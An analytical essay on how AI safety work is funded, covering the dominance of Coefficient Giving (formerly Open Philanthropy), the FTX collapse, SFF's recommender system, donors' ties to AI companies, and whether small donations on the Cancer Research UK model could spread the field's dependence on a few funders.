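Open Philanthropy was the only funder large enough to replace much of the lost FTX money. In November 2022 it paused most new commitments on AI, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism for about a month while it considered how to respond. It kept its existing promises and still made some urgent grants. With more applicants competing for its money, it expected to reject some projects that it would previously have funded. It also invited applications from people whose FTX money had never arrived, or who wanted to set aside what they had received in case they had to return it.

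Open Philanthropy also had less to give. Its available assets lost almost half their value over 2022, mainly because share prices fell, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Fortunes made in technology can shrink at the same time, much as charity shops and sponsored runs all stopped raising money in spring 2020. Open Philanthropy still recommended over $650m of grants across all its causes in 2022, up from about $400m the year before. It is unclear how much of this went to grantees who lost their funding when FTX collapsed.

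The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, also became stricter. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) estimates that 28% of the grants the fund made earlier in 2022 would have failed its new standard. The fund could not have replaced the lost money independently, because about 45% of its funding in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. The field had briefly had two donors with billions to give, but after November 2022 it depended more than ever on Open Philanthropy.

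### How the large funders choose grants

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its staff's research, though it also invites applications for some kinds of work. Of the 119 people who work on its grants, 43 are on teams focused on AI. A typical grant needs the active approval of only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10m to help him set up an institute. Cancer Research UK, by contrast, usually puts applications through two stages of review.

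SFF relies on outside judges, whom it calls recommenders, and had twelve in 2025. Each recommender estimates how much good an applicant would do with its first dollars, and with further dollars as its funding grows. These estimates form a curve for each applicant, and software uses the curves to simulate how each recommender would divide a budget. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much money each should direct, and can adjust the final amounts.

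This method lets an organisation win a large grant from a few enthusiasts even if everyone else is doubtful. The recommenders were divided into three tracks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, was offered $1.6m in 2025. Almost all of it came from the three recommenders in the Freedom Track, while the six in the Main Track supplied only $46,000. A committee that averaged its members' scores might well have turned the institute down.

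The process worked less smoothly in 2026. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2m to $4m, but it recommended $31.2m. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the rounds, acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from evaluators, and some projects they had recommended did not go forward. The company now asks a panel of nine outside organisations for advice on disputed grants. It has named four of them, and at least three of those were on Tallinn's list of grants in 2025, so they are not fully independent of him.

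SFF also makes faster "speculation grants". About 40 people each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for these grants, which they can make without waiting for a round. Several other large funders don't take general applications. Macroscopic, for example, finds most of its grants itself and doesn't answer most proposals.

### When a donor changes course

A grantee can lose its main source of money even if its work has not got worse. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several smaller subjects, and people who worked on them had to look for other donors. Open Philanthropy later asked new philanthropists, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, to support areas and organisations that Good Ventures was "not well-positioned to support".

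Donors can also change their minds about a researcher. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant to an independent researcher over public statements it found objectionable. The researcher kept an earlier speculation grant but lost the rest. Cancer Research UK's supporters have no practical way to stop the grant of a scientist whose statements they dislike.

Donors do not always give as much as they announce. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it would give $20m a year to AI safety. Manifund found little sign that it had done so, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website.

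The biggest change at present favours grantees. The head of Coefficient's work on AI now expects very powerful AI sooner than before, and Coefficient has encouraged organisations to propose larger plans. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5m from Coefficient in April 2025 and $22.7m in October 2026, which is apparently one year's share of the $68m. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. If Coefficient changed its view again when the grant ended, Epoch AI would need to find about $23m a year elsewhere, two-thirds of what Tallinn gave to all the organisations in SFF's main round combined.

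FAR.AI, another research organisation, has spread its risk better. It secured over $30m in commitments in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and a fund backed by AI companies, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But this list doesn't show how much each funder gave. Tallinn's SFF grant was $919,000, about 3% of the total, and most of it depended on FAR.AI raising money from other donors.

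### The argument for a few large donors

Coefficient Giving favours large, quick grants because it thinks that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within the next few years. Organisations need months or years to hire people and make plans, so it argues that a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. British cancer charities took about sixty years to move from rich patrons to mass giving, which is longer than AI safety has if Coefficient is even roughly right about the timing.

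Large donors can also pay for a subject before the public cares about it. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn were funding AI safety years before most people had used a chatbot. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders of 2026 had all been in the field for a long time. Growing public attention to AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Without its early donors, the field would have had far fewer trained researchers when governments and companies began to look for them.

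A very large donor can afford expert staff. Unlike an individual giving $100, Coefficient's grantmakers can read a technical proposal, ask why the team has not requested more computing power, and help start an organisation that nobody has proposed. But staff time is Coefficient's main constraint. It plans to commit over $1bn in 2026 with 43 people on its AI teams, or about $23m per person, so a grantmaker has good reason to prefer one $20m project to two hundred small ones.

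Small projects can therefore wait a long time for money or miss out. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a new grants website, says that big funders take months to decide and can't handle grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The website's backers want to sell an alternative, and Coefficient has since become faster, but the gap matters because large projects often start small. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how Timaeus, a research group, began in 2023 with $143,000 from four people whom Manifund had given money to distribute. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the organisation that won Coefficient's $160m. Manifund uses the story to raise money for the same programme, and one success doesn't show how many of its other early grants failed.

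### The argument against

Much of the argument against depending on large funders comes from the funders themselves. In its appeal for more funders, Open Philanthropy argued that the field still had too little money and that new donors would create a more effective coalition. It was recruiting clients for its advice at the time, but it was also admitting that its main donor left good projects unfunded.

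Tallinn has acted on the same concern through SFF. SFF turned $9.7m of its 2025 grants into matching pledges, which an organisation receives only if other donors give too. Applicants who accepted such a pledge got a better evaluation. SFF wants the scheme to make its grantees more independent, but a small group that is bad at fundraising may end up with less money.

Zachary Robinson, who wrote Effective Ventures' announcement, drew a similar lesson from FTX about how charities are structured. Several charities had shared one legal body, so the claim against it threatened all of them. Effective Ventures decided to turn its projects into separate organisations, which Robinson expected to make effective altruism more resilient despite the extra cost. The change protects the organisations from each other's legal troubles, but any that share Coefficient as a donor could still lose its money.

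More funders don't necessarily bring more opinions, because the same people may advise several of them. Two of SFF's recommenders in 2025, Nate Soares and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, are also evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a new scheme that expects to distribute about $45m in its first round. JueYan Zhang runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. The FTX Future Fund had the same weakness. Kahn pointed out that it gave $15m to Longview, which listed two of the fund's leading figures as advisers. Experts in a small field are bound to know one another, and cancer scientists also review their colleagues' work. But if most of these people share a mistaken idea of how AI will go wrong, a researcher with a different idea may be turned down by every funder.

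The most awkward problem is the donors' connection to the companies that AI safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, announced in May 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, also took part. People who worry about AI had an understandable reason to back a company that promised to take safety seriously, but investing also gave them an interest in its success. This could make their grantees hesitate to call for strict limits on such companies.

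Coefficient has tried to remove this conflict from its newer investments. In October 2026 it announced that by default it and Good Ventures would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient therefore gains nothing financially if a new law helps one of those companies, and the foundation's work, providing mosquito nets, is unrelated to AI policy. This is a good answer to the charge of self-interest but not to the charge of excessive influence, because Coefficient still decides which policy groups get most of the money.

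Having several large donors with expert staff would keep the advantages that Coefficient claims and avoid most of the dangers, which come from having only one donor of that size. Five independent donors with $200m each could act as quickly and take as many risks, and a grantee could survive the loss of any one of them. Finding a second and third large funder is therefore more urgent for AI safety than choosing between a few rich donors and many small ones.

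### New money from governments and AI companies

Governments have begun to pay for outside research. The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models, runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27m for alignment research. Its backers include the British government, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, but nobody has published how much each one gave. In the United States, two federal research agencies offer universities about $1.5m per project for a year's work on understanding and controlling AI systems.

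State money has the advantage of not depending on one person's fortune. But the known sums are still small compared with Coefficient's, and a government may hesitate to pay for work that criticises its policies.

Some new private donors are also independent. Astralis, based in Britain and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50m over three to seven years, or about €7m to €17m a year. Lisa Beckers, who manages the foundation the two set up, said the field needed "more independent capital". It would take dozens of donors giving that much to match Coefficient.

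Most of the new wealth comes from the AI industry. Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, has promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it values at $250m over five years. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250m in 2026, which would make it the second-largest funder in the field. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130m of grants for what it calls AI resilience, which also includes defence against cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of those grants or a way to apply for them.

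If Manifund's forecasts are right, Coefficient's share of AI safety funding will fall from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, or to 62% if the OpenAI Foundation's money is excluded. A large part of the apparent improvement therefore comes from a foundation whose wealth depends on OpenAI, one of the companies that safety researchers study.

Anthropic's founders could add far more. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that the company's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They can do so under the structure Anthropic set out for its public share sale without losing the special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Coefficient is preparing for what it calls a potential wave of new philanthropic funding, but does not know its size or timing. No one knows how much of the founders' money will go to AI safety.

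Seven donors would reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna. But all seven fortunes are largely in Anthropic shares, so they would rise and fall together, and an organisation funded by several of the founders would be less secure than it looked. It might also struggle to publish a damning test of Anthropic's models. Unless the founders loosen their ties to the company, their gifts will mostly shift the field's dependence from one couple to one industry.

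They could reduce the financial risk by selling shares early and spreading the proceeds over many investments, as the Wellcome Trust began to do in 1986. To protect the grantees' independence, they would have to give the money irrevocably to people with no stake in Anthropic and let those people choose the grants.

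## Attempts to fund AI safety from small donations

In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ran its first fundraiser in six years. About 350 people gave $1.8m, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), and the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched $1.6m of it. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9m and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10m. The roughly 350 donors supplied 11% of the $16.3m total, and Moskovitz 61%.

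It was still the most successful fundraiser in MIRI's history, and 195 of the donors were new. MIRI's donors gave about $5,150 each on average, while Cancer Research UK's average regular giver gives £74 a year. About 50 of MIRI's donors gave roughly $5,000 or more, so most gave less than MIRI's average. SFF's matching offer probably brought in some of the money, since MIRI received $1.3m of the $1.8m on or after Christmas Day, when donors were trying to secure the full match before the deadline.

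### Funds open to anyone

Longview Philanthropy opened its Emerging Challenges Fund to the public in August 2022. The fund received $1.5m from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each, according to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. The fund also paid for work on risks from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, so only part of the money went to AI safety.

The figure of 2,171 donors may be too high for 2025 alone. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* gives the total since 2022 as "more than 2,000", so either nearly all of them gave in 2025 or the 2,171 counts everyone who has given since the fund began.

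Longview closed the fund in 2026. It said that a public fund takes sustained attention and that its own strength is advising major donors. The decision makes sense for Longview, which moved about $60m to AI safety in 2025. It could raise as much as a year of public donations by persuading one rich client to give $1.5m. Its private funds accept only donors who give more than $100,000.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35m, according to EA Funds, which ran it. Coefficient Giving committed ten times as much in 2025.

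The Long-Term Future Fund was open to everyone but never relied only on small donors. In *Institutional Funding*, EA Funds names Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) as its largest institutional donor, which supplied about 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022. In 2023 Open Philanthropy switched to matching other people's gifts, giving two dollars for every dollar, up to $3.5m. Donors had claimed the whole match by that December, according to EA Funds (2023), which would have required $1.75m of their own money. It isn't clear how many people gave this money, because the EA Funds dashboard counts monthly donors to all its funds together.

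The fund gave out $5m to $6m a year until 2024 but only $1.2m in 2025, according to the public grants database that Manifund used. Its managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that they closed it because they had other work they thought more valuable, other funders now made similar grants, and some of the grants they liked best created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund. They did not blame a shortage of donors.

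EA Funds has started a Transformative AI Fund for "donors of all sizes", with about $1m from its predecessor. By November 2026 the fund had not published any grants.

### Crowdfunding and regranting

Manifund lets anyone give to a project on its website, and some contributions are as small as $50. It moved about $6m in 2025 and $7.05m in the first ten months of 2026, across about 167 projects.

Much of this came from larger funders. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $1.75m through the site in 2025 and $2.77m in the first ten months of 2026, or 29% and 39% of Manifund's totals for those periods. Manifund also raised at least $2.25m in 2025 for regrantors, experts who each get $100,000 or more to give away at their own discretion (Manifund, 2025). If the regrantors spent all of it that year and none of it overlapped with the Tactical Opportunities Fund's gifts, everyone else gave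 about $2m. Manifund's bulletin gives the number of projects but not the number of donors, so it doesn't show how many people gave that $2m.

The projects can depend on very few people for their funding. According to Manifund, Forethought, which studies how the world might cope with superintelligent AI, raised $365,000 on the site in 2025. All of it came from five regrantors, including $200,000 from the AI researcher Neel Nanda.

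Large donations can fund small grants. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000. Coefficient gave it $25.6m of the $71m it has raised.

### Campaign groups

PauseAI campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. It has groups in more than 15 countries but ran on less than $600,000 in its first three years. Its French branch has just over a hundred paying members. In one December appeal, PauseAI sought €21,000 to pay stipends to ten volunteers, and other supporters promised to match each gift. The appeal's web page listed 15 donors.

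PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run, according to its director, Joseph Miller. The global organisation paid for everything until it asked national branches to raise their own money, and Miller had no funding secured beyond June 2026. The branch has since decided to accept gifts from people who want to stay anonymous, because much of the money on offer comes with that condition. Its board checks who the donors are, but outsiders can't work out how much the branch depends on the largest ones.

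ControlAI, which wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, publishes some figures for its American organisation because it registered as a lobbyist in Germany. The register of the Bundestag (2026), the German parliament, lists gifts of between €110,001 and €120,000 from February to December 2025. One donor, Secure Future Research, gave all or nearly all of this money. The entry excludes ControlAI's British company, so it is a poor guide to the group's total income.

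The Future of Life Institute is much larger. Its *2025 Audited Financial Statements* report $45.2m in contributions for the year. The income statement gives these as a single sum, so it doesn't show how many donors there were.

### Whether concern leads to giving

Millions of people have backed a demand for human control of AI, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026). This is weaker evidence of public opinion than a poll, because a campaign's supporters are not a random sample. It is even weaker evidence that they would donate to a campaign, because signing is free.

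Even so, a small fraction of supporters could change the finances of the smaller groups. If two million people supported the demand and 1% of them gave £10 a month, they would raise £2.4m a year, about twice what the Emerging Challenges Fund received in 2025. Nobody knows how many would give.

The experience of British medical charities suggests that concern about a problem is not enough to raise money for it. Stroke, mental illness and lung disease are all common and frightening, yet charities spend far less on them than on cancer. The ice bucket challenge raised millions for a rare disease, largely because friends challenged one another to give, so how people are asked may matter as much as how worried they are.

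### What AI safety lacks

Cancer charities recruit many of their most committed fundraisers from patients and bereaved families. AI safety groups have no close equivalent, because the kind of catastrophe they most want to prevent has not happened.

Campaigners could instead appeal to people who have already experienced a lesser harm from AI. PauseAI has run a campaign about jobs, hoping that people who fear losing theirs will go on to think about larger dangers. ControlAI refuses to do this and talks to the public only about extinction. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, argues that a vague dislike of AI is insufficient and sometimes harmful, because it leads to weak policies that don't stop superintelligence.

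PauseAI's approach would probably bring in more donors, while ControlAI's would probably bring in more loyal ones. Someone who gives because a chatbot threatens their job may feel misled if the money pays for mathematical research on alignment. Cancer Research UK rarely has this problem, because a donor who has lost a relative to the disease and a scientist studying how tumours grow both want fewer people to die of cancer.

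AI safety groups also find it harder to show results. A cancer charity can introduce donors to a patient who took a new drug and recovered, but if AI safety work prevents a disaster, no one will be able to name the people it saved. ControlAI instead counts the politicians who support it. It has met lawmakers more than 300 times, and 120 have publicly supported its campaign. Donors can follow these numbers from month to month, but the numbers measure political support and can't show that AI has become safer.

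PauseAI has local groups that could organise sponsored events, but so far they have mostly held meetings and protests. About 300 people joined its London march in February 2026, which it calls the largest AI safety protest to date, while Race for Life had 259,000 entrants in 2024/25. The lack of charity shops hardly matters, because Cancer Research UK's shops barely break even.

The lack of legacies is far more serious. Gifts in wills provide more than half of what Cancer Research UK has left after fundraising costs, but they take years or decades to arrive. If AI safety groups persuaded 10,700 people in their sixties to pledge a legacy next year, as many pledges as Cancer Research UK received in a recent year, most of the money would arrive in the 2040s. A group that expects AI to transform the world within ten years has little reason to spend money seeking gifts in wills.

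Tax relief is available for some gifts. According to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), its British donors can use Gift Aid if they give through Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income. Donors to PauseAI's Dutch foundation can deduct their gifts from their taxable income.

Political campaigns usually get less help from the state. ControlAI is a 501(c)(4) organisation in the United States, a non-profit that can lobby freely but whose donors generally can't deduct their gifts. In Britain a charity can campaign, but it can't exist mainly to change the law. The state will therefore add 25p to a pound given for AI safety research, but usually nothing to a pound given to a group like PauseAI UK. A public campaign is probably easier to explain to strangers than technical research, though.

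### How many donors it would take

Coefficient Giving granted about $409m (£308m at $1.33 to the pound) to AI safety in 2025. Replacing that with donations of £10 a month would take 2.6 million donors, about three times the 875,000 people who give regularly to Cancer Research UK.

A more realistic calculation includes tax relief and the cost of fundraising. If every donor were a British taxpayer giving to a charity, Gift Aid would increase donations of £120 a year to £150. If fundraising then cost 32p of every £1, as it does for donations to Cancer Research UK, £102 would be left, which is the figure used in the table.

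| Funding to replace | Amount a year | Donors needed | Compared with Cancer Research UK's regular givers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, until 2024 | $5.5m (£4.1m) | 41,000 | 5% |
| Jaan Tallinn's gifts in SFF's main round, 2026 | $34.1m (£25.6m) | 251,000 | 29% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $409m (£308m) | 3.0 million | 3.4 times |
| Coefficient Giving, forecast for 2026 | $1bn (£752m) | 7.4 million | 8.4 times |

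Even these estimates are optimistic. Cancer Research UK's regular donors give about £6 a month, not £10, and at that rate replacing Coefficient's grants for 2025 would take 5 million people. A new charity with an unfamiliar cause would probably also spend more than 32p to raise each pound. If one in ten of 3 million donors stopped giving each year, the field would have to recruit 300,000 new ones a year to maintain its income.

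AI safety groups can look for donors in any country, whereas Cancer Research UK relies mainly on donors in Britain. Three million people is a small share of adults in rich countries. But the groups would need to set up charities, claim tax relief and pay fundraisers in each country, and compete with charities that already know how to raise money there.

Smaller targets are much more plausible. PauseAI UK could cover its £100,000 a year with about 1,200 people giving £10 a month, even without Gift Aid and with fundraising costs of 32p in the pound.

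### The arguments for and against trying

The best case for seeking small donors comes from groups that large donors have been reluctant to fund. The Center for AI Policy sought to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that it would have to close within 30 days because traditional donors had declined to keep it going. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026) argues that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded part of the field relative to its urgency and potential. Gates used to run a grassroots group, and the groups wrote most of their own descriptions in the article, so it is partly an appeal on their behalf.

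PauseAI US made a similar case in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, arguing that a small gift makes more difference to it than to an established fund because, as a political organisation, it can't get money from many charitable sources. Donations from individuals of about $400 to $10,000 each had allowed its founder to leave another job and organise full-time. These are large gifts compared with those made through Race for Life, but a few dozen of them can be enough to start an organisation.

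Small donors could also give a campaign some credibility. When PauseAI asks politicians to act, it claims that voters care. Ten thousand people paying every month would be good evidence of that, and a politician could much more easily dismiss a group that depended on a few anonymous donors. The argument is weaker for a research laboratory, which has to persuade other scientists, not the public, that its results are right.

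The case against seeking small donations is that the field may soon have more money than it can use. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37bn to $100bn a year to what people intend to give to charity. If even 1% of the lower figure went to AI safety, it would be about 200 times what MIRI's 350 donors gave. EA Funds expects a shortage of organisations able to spend the money well, and recruiting small donors would take staff time that could go to starting such organisations.

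This argument is strong for research groups, if the money arrives, but weaker for groups that want to stop or restrict the companies the money would come from. An employee of an AI company may be happy to pay for research on making its models safe but not for a campaign to ban the next one. Some employees do support such campaigns, and a few large gifts from them might be worth more than years of public appeals. Even then, the campaign groups would be relying on people whose wealth depends on the AI companies.

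The harder problem in copying the cancer charities is time, since they needed about sixty years. EA Funds draws on Ransohoff's argument that the next 12 to 18 months will strongly affect whether the field grows large enough in time. Gates thinks grassroots groups need more money within weeks. Someone who starts giving £10 a month will have given £180 after 18 months, and a charity that paid a professional fundraiser to recruit them may already have spent much of that.

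Public giving sometimes grows much faster. The ice bucket challenge brought the MND Association more than the Long-Term Future Fund usually gave out in a year, but an AI safety group could not base its budget on the hope of something similar.

A group can still collect small gifts cheaply through its website and mailing list, without paying people to knock on doors. It will have lost little by trying if the decisive years for AI safety come soon, and if they come later than the field expects, it will already have some experienced fundraisers and a list of monthly donors.
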